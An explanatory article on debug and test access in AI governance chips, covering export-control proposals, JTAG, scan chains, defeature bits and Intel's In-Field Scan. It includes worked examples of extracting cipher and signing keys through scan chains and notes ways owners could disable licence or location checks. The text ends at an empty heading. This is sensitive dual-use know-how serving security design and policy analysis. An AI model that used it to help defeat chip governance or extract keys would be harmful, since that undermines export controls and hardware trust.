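# Debug and test access on AI governance chips: validating the hardware without leaving a way in

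## What is a governance chip, and why do engineers need to see inside it?

A governance chip is an AI chip with a built-in feature that enforces or proves compliance with a rule about the chip's location or use. AI chips are the processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that data centres run by the thousand to train AI models and serve them to users. The United States restricts exports of the most capable ones, above all to China, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. Border inspectors can check a shipment but have little control over where the chips go later, so several proposals would build part of the enforcement into the chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), is an early and detailed proposal of this kind.

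A chip's governance feature consists of the circuits and firmware (low-level software that runs on the chip's own controllers) that do the enforcing or proving. Like every other part of a new chip, the feature will have faults, and engineers find them through access points that the designers build in. After the sale, the chip's owner could use the same access points to read the feature's secrets or switch it off. Most chip security aims to protect an owner from outsiders, but a governance feature has to resist the owner, who is subject to the rule and has physical possession of the chip.

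### Two governance features and what they must protect

In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Illinois congressman Bill Foster (2025) proposed countering smuggling with expiring licences and circuitry that proves a chip's location.

Location verification usually works by timing how long a chip takes to reply to a landmark, a trusted server at a known location. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number, which the chip signs with a private key that exists nowhere else and sends back. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply after time *t* means the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. The owner can add delay to make the chip look farther away than it is, but cannot make it look closer. Timing replies to several landmarks narrows the area where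 the chip could be.

The timing shows only that something nearby answered, so the signature is needed to confirm that it was this chip. If the owner extracts the private key, a cheap computer in the approved data centre can sign replies as a chip that was moved to another country months ago.

A licence check instead relies on a short message, signed by the manufacturer or a regulator, that names one chip and an expiry date. When the chip starts, it checks the signature, compares the name with its own identity and the date with its own clock or counter, and unlocks its computing units only if all three are valid. In the design that CNAS sketched, a hardened security module on the chip would also check that the firmware is valid and up to date, and would block the chip from operating if either check failed. CNAS compared the arrangement to the product keys of commercial software and noted that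 some hardware vendors already use it.

Unlike the location check, which fails if someone reads a secret, the licence check fails if someone changes a value. Reading the key that verifies licence signatures doesn't help an owner, because that key is public. But an owner who replaces the key can sign their own licences, one who can turn back the counter can reuse an old licence indefinitely, and one who can set the single bit that enables the computing units needs no licence at all. Debug access commonly allows both reading secrets and changing values.

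Both features therefore depend on keys, on firmware and, where the rule includes a refusal to run, on the circuit that permits or refuses computation. The root of trust is the block that holds the chip's keys, checks the firmware before it runs, and produces signed statements about the chip's state. (The security module in the CNAS design is a root of trust that can also stop the chip.) The root of trust contains the device secret, a value unique to one chip, and derives the chip's identity keys from it. It uses those keys to sign an attestation, which is a statement about the chip's identity, firmware and settings. A remote inspector can check the signature and learn what is running and, in a careful design, whether debug access is open. Anyone outside the chip who has the device secret can forge attestations, so the inspector can no longer rely on them.

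Many chips on sale already contain a root of trust. CNAS found much of the needed functionality in products from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia, but warned that commercial versions are not typically built to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Such an attacker can attach probes or try fault injection, disturbing a running chip with, for example, a laser or a change in voltage so that it skips or alters a step. CNAS estimated that hardening the hardware would take 18 months at best and up to four years.

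### Why a finished chip is hard to see into

Before a chip is manufactured, engineers can simulate it on a computer and look at almost any signal in it. But according to *Post-Silicon Validation in the SoC Era* (Mishra, Morad and Ziv, 2017), a detailed simulation runs about a billion times slower than the real chip, so starting an operating system would take years instead of seconds. Engineers can load the design into reconfigurable chips and do the same job in hours, but then they can watch only a few thousand internal signals, which they must choose in advance.

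A manufactured chip runs at full speed with real software, so it meets situations that no simulation reached, but engineers can observe only about a hundred of its signals in any one run. Changing which signals they can see takes some hours of recompilation on a model of the chip, but on the chip itself it can require a redesign and another round of manufacture. Post-silicon validation, the checking of manufactured chips for faults before volume sale, is slow mainly for this reason, and engineers have to do it against a launch date that the company may have set years earlier.

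Chip designers therefore build observation circuits into the product. Mishra and colleagues estimated in 2017 that over 20 per cent of the area of a typical system-on-chip serves silicon validation. A system-on-chip combines about a hundred ready-made blocks on one piece of silicon, and the share may well differ for an AI chip of 2026. Even so, the estimate suggests that observation circuits run deep through a chip, so a cautious designer could not simply leave them out as if they were a single connector.

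Engineers *test* a chip to find manufacturing defects, such as a broken wire or two wires that touch, which affect individual copies. They *debug* it to find design errors, which affect every copy because the circuit was drawn wrong. The main tool for test is the scan chain, while debug requires sending commands to a running or halted processor and reading its responses. The two overlap, since a debug engineer who has stopped a chip will often use the scan chains to read its state. But different people do them in different places, and a lock that covers only one leaves the other kind of access open.

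### The scan chain in four cells

Most of a digital chip is gates, which compute, and storage cells, which each hold one bit between ticks of the clock. At every tick, each cell stores the value computed by the gates that feed it, which take their inputs from other cells. A tester can connect only to the chip's pins, and a signal may take many ticks to travel between a pin and a broken gate.

To overcome this distance, designers link the cells into a scan chain. They give each cell a second input, which comes from the neighbouring cell, and a switch that selects between the two inputs. In normal operation, the cells take their input from the gates. In test mode, they take it from their neighbours and form one long shift register. At each tick, every bit moves one place along, a new bit enters at one end and an old one leaves at the other.

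Take a chain of four cells, A, B, C and D, and suppose that the ordinary logic computes their next values like this:

- A becomes B AND C
- B becomes A OR D
- C becomes NOT B
- D becomes 1 if A and C differ, and 0 otherwise

To test the AND gate, the tester has to set both of its inputs to 1, and can do this by loading 0, 1, 1, 0 into A, B, C, D. The tester shifts the four bits in, switches to normal mode for exactly one tick, and switches back.

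| Tick | Mode | Bit in | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shift | 0 | 0 | ? | ? | ? |
| 2 | shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | ? | ? |
| 3 | shift | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ? |
| 4 | shift | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | normal | none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The tester then shifts the result out, starting with D, and reads 1, 0, 0, 1 on a good chip. If a defect holds the output of the AND gate at 0, cell A ends up with 0 and the tester reads 1, 0, 0, 0, with the last bit revealing the defect.

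Real chips have millions of cells in many parallel chains. Software works out test patterns beforehand that exercise nearly every gate, and the factory machine only compares bits. The operator doesn't need to know what the chip is for, which makes scan convenient but also hazardous, because it works the same way on sensitive cells. If cells A to D held four bits of a key, shifting out would reveal them, and if D were the bit that unlocks the computing units, shifting in a 1 would unlock them.

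### JTAG, debug mode and the locks on them

Outside tools reach test and debug functions through a standard serial port, IEEE 1149.1, which engineers call JTAG after the Joint Test Action Group that drafted it. The port needs only four wires: data in, data out, a clock and a mode signal. A tool first shifts in an instruction, which selects one of the chip's internal registers, and then shifts data through that register. The group originally designed the port to check the solder joints between chips on a circuit board without touching each pin. Chip makers have since connected other functions to the same four wires, including internal scan chains, memory tests and processor debug. Factory machines usually feed scan data through many pins at once, because one wire is slow, but the JTAG port is often still accessible on a finished board.

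Debug mode lets an outside tool halt a processor and read or change its memory and registers. Unlike scan, which works on unlabelled cells, it lets an engineer work with the running program. The engineer can stop the firmware just before the licence check, look at the values it is about to compare, change one and let it continue. This is by far the best way to find out why the check rejects valid licences, but an owner could use the same steps to make it accept an invalid one.

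The locks on debug and test access depend on fuses, which are one-time-programmable bits that permanently record a setting or part of a key. Some fuses record the chip's life-cycle state (test, production, returned or scrapped), which determines what access is allowed. Nobody can restore a blown fuse by ordinary means, so the state can move forward but not back. Access is open in the test state and locked in the production state unless an authorized party performs a debug unlock, the procedure that reopens debug access. Designs differ considerably in who is authorized and how they prove it.

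### One chip from first silicon to sale

When the first copies of a new design arrive at the maker's laboratory, they may well not switch on. Most of the built-in instruments don't work until the chip has power, so engineers can see little of what is happening inside. In the routine Mishra and colleagues described, engineers put the chip on a special debug board and strip down its configuration until something runs reliably, typically leaving out power management, security and the normal start-up sequence. That takes from a few days to a week. Restoring the features one by one can take several more weeks.

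Security is among the first features engineers disable when they start up a new chip, so the first governance chip will probably run with its governance feature off. The design has to include a configuration in which the computing units work without that feature, or engineers could not get the chip running. Whether the feature can be relied on later depends on whether anyone can still reach that configuration.

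During these first weeks, which engineers call bring-up, access is limited to the maker's circuit designers and firmware programmers, along with specialists from the firms that supplied individual blocks. They need both scan and debug access. As validation widens, the maker also sends engineering samples, which are early chips with debug access open, to server builders and large customers, who have to write software and design boards before the launch. Some of these samples are never returned.

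For mass production, the work moves to factories that the company often does not own. A contract manufacturer tests the chips while they are still on the wafer, and a packaging firm, frequently in another country, tests them again after assembly. Both need the scan chains but not processor debug. At this stage the company may also use defeature bits, hidden settings that turn off a faulty function, to save chips that would otherwise be scrapped.

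The next step is key provisioning, which gives the chip its identity. Either the chip generates its own device secret from a source of randomness, or a guarded machine on the factory floor writes one into the fuses. Only the public half of the identity key derived from this secret should leave the chip. The maker signs a certificate for the public key so that an inspector can later recognise the chip as genuine. The factory then blows the fuses that hide the secret from everything except the root of trust, and moves the chip's life-cycle state to production. If a factory provisions keys before its last scan test and leaves the secret's cells in the scan chain, whoever controls the test machine can shift the secret out.

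After the sale, a data-centre operator needs ordinary diagnostics such as temperatures, error counts and load, but has no routine need for scan or debug access. The maker sometimes still needs that access, because customers return chips that fail and it wants to know whether the flaw affects one chip or every copy. Mishra and colleagues treated this work on chips in the field as a continuation of validation, since it uses the same built-in debug circuits. They also pointed out that it leaves very little time, because attackers can exploit many such flaws as soon as they become known.

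### Two requirements that contradict each other

Validation engineers want to be able to read and set every internal signal on a chip. Security engineers want secret signals to be readable, and protected signals settable, only within the block that uses them. On an ordinary chip, they can compromise. A phone maker may accept that someone with a laboratory and a few months could break into one phone, since most owners don't want to attack their own device. But the owner of ten thousand export-controlled chips may want to attack them and have the laboratory to do it, and a method that works on one chip may work on all of them.

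Engineers need debug access to validate the governance feature itself, so closing all access early for security could leave faults in that feature undetected. A faulty licence check may reject valid licences and idle a customer's data centre, or it may accept expired ones without anyone complaining. Engineers who can see about a hundred signals already miss errors, and hiding more signals for security makes errors easier to miss.

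The maker's test and debug access exists on the chip whether or not anyone adds a governance feature, and whether it amounts to a back door depends on how well the maker closes it. CNAS argued that on-chip governance requires no insecure back doors, which is a fair claim about the feature's design but doesn't cover the maker's access.

### The law in December 2026

No American statute yet requires a governance feature. The closest is the Chip Security Act, a May 2025 bill that would have the Commerce Department require exported AI chips to come with a way to detect diversion to countries such as China. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include the measure in the annual defence bill. People familiar with the talks described the changes to it as minimal. The negotiators had not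 yet released the final wording, and Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

Representative Bill Huizenga's full draft from June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), defined a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include on-site audits, written declarations by a reliable company, and timed signals to a landmark server. The department would choose among them. As Laiba Rehman (2026) noted of an earlier version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, inspections are only one option, and the chips need no mechanism until a year after enactment. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, thought a year was far too long.

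The June draft contains no mention of debug or test access. Three of its provisions come close:

- The final rule may oblige companies to report evidence of tampering, including efforts to disable or spoof a mechanism. In the March version that Rehman quoted, the rule had to include such a duty. By June it was optional.
- Later assessments would have to examine ways of preventing tampering, and estimate what it would cost to defeat them at scale.
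- A company's declarations would count only if it kept secure control of the chips, including their repair.

An owner who forced open a debug port to disable a location check would very likely be tampering in this sense. But the draft does not expressly require manufacturers to lock the port, and the department would have to add that requirement by regulation.

The Act is about finding chips, and Huizenga added a provision that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, geofencing (a block on operation outside a permitted area), or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. The limit on physical changes matters for debug access. If the first location checks arrive as software and firmware on existing designs, they will rely on whatever debug locks those designs already have, which the makers chose with other attackers in mind.

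The industry's view of the bill has been shifting. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that the requirements were untested and possibly unworkable. Foster, a co-sponsor, has since told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives assured him privately, but never in writing, that the company could comply. The news site Infobae relayed his account and added that Nvidia had not confirmed it.

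On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced, on its own initiative, that it would require some foreign cloud providers that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets them show American auditors which chips they have and where. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) described the tool as an open-source program that runs on the customer's servers, collects read-only measurements and sends them to a cloud service run by Nvidia. On the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it adds cryptographic attestation, so the evidence from those chips can be trusted only if the keys inside them stay secret.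 Nvidia has given no starting date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for customers who do not comply.

Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would go further by requiring licences to operate advanced processors, with each chip verifying its own licence first, Infobae reported. He can expect resistance from Nvidia, which declared in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reported the company's argument that such features would give hackers a way in. That argument has some force against a licence check, which an attacker could abuse to shut down somebody else's data centre. It applies with equal force to careless debug unlocks, which chips already have.

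## Why not shut off test access for good once a chip works?

The simplest lock is a fuse that the maker blows on every chip before sale, disabling all test and debug access. Some makers already do this. According to ASSET InterTech, which sells test tools, they often do it by cutting off the mode signal, one of the JTAG port's four wires. The port's controller needs that signal to change state, so without it the controller stays in reset and ignores every instruction.

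A debug unlock usually depends on a key, and somebody can steal the key, bribe its holder or order the company to use it. Shutting off test access for good would leave no such key, and the maker could truthfully tell customers and governments that it has no way in. An attacker with a good laboratory might still get around the fuse, but that is much harder than plugging in a debug tool with a stolen key.

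Shutting off test access for good would make it harder for the maker to analyse failed chips and to correct design errors found late. Server builders would lose a way to test their boards, and data centres would lose a way to find chips that compute wrong answers.

### Failed chips and board tests

With scan access, engineers can rerun the factory's test patterns on a returned chip, see which cells hold the wrong bits, and narrow the fault to a few gates, which they can then examine under a microscope. Without it, they know only that the fault is somewhere among billions of transistors.

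Rambus' *Debug Access Control* (2018), a product note for a root of trust, says makers must disable test features before a chip ships and be able to re-enable them securely when a defective one comes back. ASSET InterTech likewise asked what a maker could do if failures started to spread through a product line and JTAG was the only way to investigate them. Both companies have a commercial interest because they sell products for this purpose, but the problem they describe is real.

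Permanently closing test access is less of a problem for diagnosing design errors, because engineers can often reproduce them on samples the maker has kept with test access open. They can't do this when a fault came with age or appears only on one customer's boards. Such faults matter more in a governance chip than in most chips. If the chip keeps computing after its licence has expired, the regulator will want to know whether the owner tampered with it or a circuit wore out, and permanent closure would remove one of the best ways to find out.

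Server builders still need a chip's test port to check solder joints. Boards often connect the JTAG ports of several chips in series, so one port stuck in reset can also block test access to the other chips. ASSET InterTech called closing the port completely unacceptable because board test, system test and software debugging all use it.

But a maker can close debug access without closing the whole port. ASSET InterTech gives the example of NXP's i.MX 6 processors, which have fuses for three settings. The default leaves everything open, the second opens debug access to a tool that can answer a challenge using a secret key, and the third permanently blocks every security-sensitive function. A separate option disables the port's controller entirely. A governance chip could keep the test cells at its pins reachable while permanently closing its internal scan chains and processor debug.

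The designers would have to check that nothing else stays reachable by accident. ASSET InterTech warned that undocumented JTAG instructions often lead to hidden factory scan or debug functions, which an attacker can find by trying the unlisted codes.

### Chips that compute wrong answers without warning

Some faulty chips produce wrong results without crashing or reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. For example, a multiplier returns a wrong number under certain conditions, the program uses it, and nobody notices until the result looks odd. AI training is vulnerable to this because one job runs on thousands of chips for weeks, and the chips constantly exchange results.

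*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) classified the interruptions of a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs and attributed 37 of them, or 5.5 per cent, to silent corruption or other numerical trouble. Faults in the GPUs' main memory caused four times as many interruptions. The silent cases often needed manual investigation because nothing indicated which machine was at fault. The engineers eventually built a version of the training program that gives exactly the same output for the same input. They ran it on one machine at a time, so that a difference between two runs would point to faulty hardware.

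*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, presented at a systems conference in July 2026, used a detector that runs during training. A lightweight first stage looks for signs of corruption, and a second stage verifies them. Across 35 million GPU-hours, the detector confirmed 18 incidents, identified 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by less than one per cent.

That is one incident in about two million GPU-hours, or one every two and a half days on 32,000 GPUs. The 37 interruptions in the other study work out to about one every two days, assuming the usual eight GPUs per server. The similarity may be partly luck, since the two studies counted different things, and the 37 include numerical failures that may not have come from hardware. Both studies counted only detected corruption, so the true rates are probably higher.

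Some chips go bad after they leave the factory, so better testing there would not solve this. *Connecting the impact of silent data corruption with different training characteristics* describes machines that were healthy at first and began to corrupt data during long training jobs, as they aged or as hidden defects developed. Error-correcting codes protect some memories and network links, but not every block of a chip. Data centres therefore have to keep testing chips they have already bought.

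They can do much of this without any test access. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), a Meta paper on training with AMD's GPUs, describes how Meta's software recomputes a training step and compares checksums. If the results differ, all the GPUs in the machine do the same calculation, and the software identifies the one whose result differs from the rest and removes the machine from service. The paper reports that the same check, run on machines before they join the training pool, catches more than twice as much silent corruption as the chip vendor's diagnostic tool.

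This is the best evidence that owners of fully closed chips could still find most of the faulty ones. But such a check exercises only the circuits that training uses, so it would not reveal a fault in the logic that compares a licence's expiry date with the chip's clock. It also does not show where in the chip a fault is, which the maker needs to know to prevent further faults.

### In-Field Scan: factory tests on a sold processor

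Intel took a different approach and kept scan testing available on chips after sale. Its In-Field Scan feature lets data-centre operators test the cores of some Xeon server processors, starting with the fourth generation, while the machine stays in service. The feature covers central processors rather than AI chips, but it shows how a maker can offer scan tests without handing over the scan chains. Intel lists three kinds of test:

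| Test | What it checks | Source of the patterns | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan at Field | the logic of one core, through its scan chains | Intel | up to 200 ms per core |
| Array self-test | caches and other memory arrays in the cores | a test module in each core | under 5 ms in total |
| Structural test | further faults in a core, using ordinary instructions with debug hooks and other internal test circuits | Intel | under 200 ms |

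For the scan test, customers run a subset of the patterns that Intel uses in its own factories, as Intel explained in 2025. The structural test goes further by imitating the factory's screening environment and using the same test suite, according to *In-Field Scan* in the Linux kernel documentation.

The customer cannot simply write a pattern and run it. Intel supplies a file of test patterns for each processor version, and downloading it requires an account under a non-disclosure agreement. The file also contains hashes, which are short fingerprints of the patterns, calculated so that any change to a pattern changes its fingerprint. Joseph (2022), in *platform/x86/intel/ifs*, a contribution to the Linux driver from an Intel engineer, set out how the processor uses them:

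1. The driver passes the hashes to the processor.
2. The driver passes the patterns in chunks, and the processor compares each chunk with its hash.
3. If they match, the processor copies the chunk into a protected area of memory. If they don't, it reports a failure.

The protected copy prevents an attacker from swapping the pattern between the check and the test. The scheme is secure only if the processor also confirms that the hashes came from Intel, since someone who altered a pattern could calculate a matching hash. The Linux kernel documentation mentions a status code for loading the hashes but doesn't explain how the processor verifies their origin.

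During a test, the core stops its normal work for up to 200 milliseconds while the others continue. After the structural test, it returns to its earlier state and resumes. The operator learns whether the core passed, failed or was left untested, and receives an error code, whereas the operator of an ordinary factory tester can read every bit that leaves the chain. Intel's microcode, the low-level program inside the processor, enforces a three-minute wait between scan tests of the same core, so testing as often as possible would take up only about 0.1% of the core's time.

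Scan tests also find faults that other tests miss. Intel offers a second tool that runs ordinary calculations and checks the answers, and has found that each tool catches failures the other doesn't. Like Intel, Trock, Mahadevan and colleagues (2024) want scan tests in data centres. Their paper, *Deterministic In-Fleet Scan Test for a Cloud Computing Platform*, notes that field errors are hard to detect and may affect an application only days or months after a chip enters service.

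A governance chip could borrow the general arrangement of In-Field Scan, in which the maker writes the test patterns, the chip rejects any others, and the result contains no internal data. But In-Field Scan tests processor cores, and extending it to the root of trust would mean running patterns through the cells that hold the keys. A mistake would also have greater consequences, because an owner who got the chip to accept their own patterns could set the internal signals of any block the test reaches.

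### Late design errors and defeature bits

Chip makers routinely sell processors with design errors, because nobody can check every situation that a chip with billions of transistors may encounter. Some errors affect security. *When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018) drew on a competition held that year, in which 54 teams spent 12 weeks looking for security flaws that the organisers had planted in a chip design. It concluded that existing checking methods miss certain classes of flaw that an attacker can exploit from software, and warned that such flaws may be impossible to patch and could force a recall.

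Engineers need debug access mainly to find the cause of a design error. They usually correct the error on chips already sold by sending out new firmware or changing a setting, and neither requires an open debug port if the chip accepts signed updates. So a maker could permanently close debug access on the chips it sells and still repair them, if its engineers can reproduce the error on their own samples. But the repair may need a circuit that the designers built into the chip in advance.

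Defeature bits are circuits that let a chip's maker turn off a faulty function, which may avoid a recall or another round of manufacture. They are most useful for functions that are new and complicated, as a governance feature would be, and these are also the functions most likely to have errors.

Suppose a chip uses a counter to measure the age of its licence, and the counter sometimes jumps ahead when the chip wakes from a low-power state. The maker discovers this after selling 50,000 chips. Valid licences appear to have expired, and customers' data centres stop working. Fixing the counter would mean replacing all 50,000 chips. If the designers included a bit that makes the computing units ignore the licence check, the maker could get the data centres running again within days.

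An owner who can set that bit, such as a smuggler, can also run the chip without a licence, because the maker included the bit to let the chip compute when its governance feature doesn't work. The owner might reach the bit through debug access, a scan chain or altered firmware, or use fault injection to disturb the chip as it reads the setting.

Storing the setting in a fuse doesn't remove the problem. If blowing the fuse turns the feature off, the maker can disable the feature after the sale, but so can an owner who gains control of the circuit that blows fuses. If blowing the fuse turns the feature on permanently, the factory can blow it before the sale, and the owner can't easily reverse that. But the maker can't reverse it either, and has to replace the chips if the feature fails.

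A narrower defeature bit would do less harm. In the example, it would let the maker disable the low-power state that upsets the counter and leave the licence check running, though the chip would use somewhat more electricity. Designers can include such a bit only if they guess which part will fail. For failures they don't foresee, they could replace the off switch with a fallback, such as a simpler check that requires a fresh signed message from the maker every day. The chip's attestations could also include the state of every defeature bit, so that an inspector would notice if the governance feature was turned off. That helps only if the chip still sends attestations, and a smuggled chip with its licence check disabled can keep running without sending any.

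### Why engineers find the conflict hard to settle

Researchers at Intel and elsewhere examined this conflict between validation and security years before the CNAS proposal. In *Correctness and security at odds*, Ray, Yang and colleagues (2015) warned that circuits built in for validation can enable subtle attacks. They thought a solution would require security, validation, test and architecture teams to work closely together.

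Validation engineers can't say exactly which signals they'll need, because nobody knows beforehand where the errors will be. They often choose their observation circuits with little knowledge of the security rules, and keep changing them late in the project, sometimes after the first chips have come back from the factory. Even if the validation and security teams agree on a list of secrets to hide, the security team may remove a signal that turns out to be essential or overlook one that leaks a secret.

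The chip's layout can also create conflicts between signals that seem unrelated. A harmless signal from a memory controller has to cross the chip to reach a pin where engineers can observe it. If its route passes through the root of trust, the rule that nothing inside that block may be visible will hide the harmless signal too. Designers may not know the route until long after they have chosen which signals to observe.

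Makers tend to leave some test access open even when they lock a chip for sale, because they expect to investigate problems later. Hely's slides on debug circuits list the users at that stage as the chip's designer, the equipment maker, the operating-system vendor and outside software developers. That list is too long for a governance chip, since any of them might be the owner or work for the owner.

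Ray and colleagues described their own remedy only as an approach they were contemplating. Later research has tried putting the rules in one programmable controller. Small circuits around each block, built onto the existing test and debug connections, report to the controller, which determines who may see what. Engineers can then examine the rules in one place and revise them when the debug circuits change. On a governance chip, the controller would also be a target, because an owner who could replace its firmware could grant themselves access to everything.

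### The options that remain

It is still reasonable to shut off some access permanently, such as processor debug inside the root of trust. Few people need it after the sale, and an intruder there could do the most damage. The maker could close that access with a fuse, keep some samples with debug open but no genuine identity keys for its own investigations, and accept that it will never explain some of the failures in returned chips. It would have to be confident in the feature before blowing the fuse, which is a reason to validate for longer and launch later.

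Locking test access but letting authorized people reopen it keeps failure analysis possible, and Rambus and ASSET InterTech recommend this approach. It suits the computing units, which contain most of the circuits and will therefore have most of the faults. But it reintroduces a key that somebody can steal or misuse, and unlocking the computing units must not give access to the circuit that permits them to run.

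The maker could also leave a narrow set of tests permanently available, as Intel does, so that data centres can find failing chips without sending them away or asking anyone to unlock them. These tests can show that a chip needs replacing, but rarely why it failed. A maker could use all three approaches on one chip, with a different rule for each block, if it can keep the blocks' scan chains and debug connections separate.

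## How can a scan chain reveal a secret key?

Anyone who can shift a scan chain can read the cells in it, so designers usually leave the cells that hold a key out of the chain or store the key in a memory that the chain doesn't reach. The key can still leak when the chip uses it, because the chip mixes the key with other data and stores the result in ordinary cells, which are in the chain so that engineers can test them. Someone who can read the result and knows the other data can often work out the key.

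*Test Versus Security* (Da Rolt, Das and colleagues, 2014), a survey of the first ten years of this research, describes a procedure that all the known attacks share. The attacker resets the chip, gives it an input they choose, and lets it encrypt that input for one or a few clock cycles. They then switch to test mode, which freezes the half-finished result in the cells, and shift it out. If one reading isn't enough to determine the key, they reset the chip and try another input.

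The attack works because it stops the chip early in the encryption. A cipher, which is a method for encrypting data with a key, typically repeats a simple step called a round. AES, the most widely used cipher, has ten rounds when the key is 128 bits long. After the last round, every bit of the output depends on every bit of the key, and nobody knows a practical way to work back to the key. After only one round, each part of the result depends on a small part of the key, so an attacker can solve for the key one part at a time.

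### A four-bit example

PRESENT is a small cipher for devices such as radio tags and sensors. Its keys have at least 80 bits, but one step of the cipher with a four-bit key is enough to show how the attack works. Four bits can be written as one hexadecimal digit, where the letters A to F stand for 10 to 15.

The chip first combines the input with the key by XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they are the same. It then looks up the result in a fixed, public substitution table, S:

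| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S(x) | C | 5 | 6 | B | 9 | 0 | A | D | 3 | E | F | 8 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the key is 9 and the attacker chooses the input 3. In binary, 0011 XOR 1001 is 1010, or A. The table turns A into F, and the chip stores F in four cells. The attacker switches to test mode and shifts out 1111.

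No two entries in the table are the same, so F can only have come from A. XOR undoes itself, so the attacker calculates A XOR 3 and gets 9, the key. The full cipher applies the same table to 16 groups of four bits, so one reading after its first round would reveal 64 bits of the key in the same way.

### When the order of the cells is unknown

An outsider doesn't normally know which cell each bit in the outgoing stream came from, because the order depends on where the design software placed the cells on the silicon. Suppose the attacker has found the right four cells but can't tell which is which.

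They run the chip again with the input 2. Now 2 XOR 9 is B, and S(B) is 8, or 1000. The two results, F and 8, differ in three bits, and they would still differ in three bits if the cells were in any other order. The attacker calculates how many bits would differ under each of the 16 possible keys. Eight keys (0, 1, 4, 5, 8, 9, A and B) give three, and the other eight give two. That count alone has halved the number of possible keys, and two more inputs finish the job:

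| Input | Input XOR key | Stored result | Bits that differ from the first result | Keys still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | F (1111) | – | 16 |
| 2 | B | 8 (1000) | 3 | 8 |
| 7 | E | 1 (0001) | 3 | 2 (9 and B) |
| 0 | 9 | E (1110) | 1 | 1 (9) |

The first result is 1111, which looks the same in any order, so the attacker would recognise F at once. They can't rely on getting such a result, and many chips disguise it by XORing a second key onto it before storing it. But the second key flips the same bits in every reading, so it doesn't change the number of places where two readings differ.

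### The published attacks on DES, AES and signing keys

Yang, Wu and Karri published the first attack of this kind in *Scan Based Side Channel Attack on Data Encryption Standard* (2004). Their target, DES, was an American encryption standard with a 56-bit key. To locate the relevant cells, they encrypted pairs of inputs that differed in one bit and checked which positions in the stream changed. According to Da Rolt and colleagues, this took 64 pairs, one for each bit of the input. Three more inputs then revealed the 48 key bits that DES uses in its first round, and the attackers could find the other eight by continuing into the next two rounds.

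AES was harder to attack because its circuit usually mixes in two keys before it stores anything. *Secure Scan* (Yang, Wu and Karri, 2005) describes a common design of this kind. In one clock tick, the circuit XORs the input with a first key, looks up each byte in a substitution table, mixes the bytes together, XORs the result with a second key, and stores it in 128 cells. The keys are outside the scan chain.

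To locate the cells, the attacker changes one byte of the input and compares the readings. Only 32 of the 128 cells depend on that byte. In a software simulation, finding all 32 took six inputs on average and 15 in the worst case. The register has four such groups, so locating all the cells takes about 24 inputs.

The attacker then encrypts two inputs that differ only in the last bit of one byte, and counts how many of the 32 cells differ. The second key cancels out, as in the four-bit example. The count is always between 7 and 25, and four counts (9, 12, 23 and 24) can each come from only one pair of values entering the substitution table. A count of 9, for example, means the values were 226 and 227. XORing those values with the chosen inputs gives the key byte except for its last bit, because the count doesn't show which input became 226 and which became 227. Repeating this for all 16 bytes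 leaves 65,536 possible keys, which a computer can try almost instantly.

Yang and colleagues put the total at 544 chosen inputs on average. But they also say that each key byte takes about 32 *pairs* of inputs, so the true number may be nearer a thousand. Either number is far smaller than the 2<sup>128</sup> keys that someone without scan access would have to search.

A governance chip's most valuable secret is probably the private key it uses to sign attestations and location replies. Signing uses public-key cryptography, in which the chip often works through the key one bit at a time. Da Rolt and colleagues described attacks on two common kinds, RSA and elliptic curves. In RSA, the chip raises a number to a secret power. At each step it squares its running result and, if the next key bit is 1, also multiplies by the original input. If the input is 3 and the register storing the result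 holds 3 after the first step, it will hold 9 after the second if the next bit is 0, and 27 if it is 1. The attacker reads the register, keeps the guess that matches and moves to the next bit, so recovering a 2,048-bit key takes 2,048 choices between two values.

Some signature schemes instead do this step-by-step calculation with a fresh random number for each signature, which makes measurements harder to repeat. But anyone who learns that random number can calculate the private key from the signature.

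### Test compression is a weak defence

Shifting out every bit separately would take too long on a large chip, so designers divide the cells among many short chains and compress the outgoing bits. A typical compressor XORs many bits into one, which shows only whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even. Some researchers thought this would stop scan attacks, since the attacker never sees the value of any individual cell.

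In the four-bit example, an attacker could still find the key if the chip revealed only whether the stored result has an odd or even number of 1s. Input 3 produces F, which has four 1s, and input 2 produces 8, which has one. The output changes from even to odd, and only the same eight keys as before would make it change. Input 7 reduces them to 9 and B, and input 8 rules out B. The attacker needs four inputs, the same number as when all four cells were visible.

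Da Rolt and colleagues listed successful attacks on AES, RSA and elliptic-curve circuits with this kind of compression, including designs that also mask some of the bits. They concluded that designers shouldn't count compression as a defence. They also noted that it's simpler to bypass the compressor. Many large designs have a second test mode that does this, because engineers can't easily locate a fault from compressed results. An attacker who reaches that mode can shift out the cells' contents uncompressed.

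### Reading the weights of a neural network

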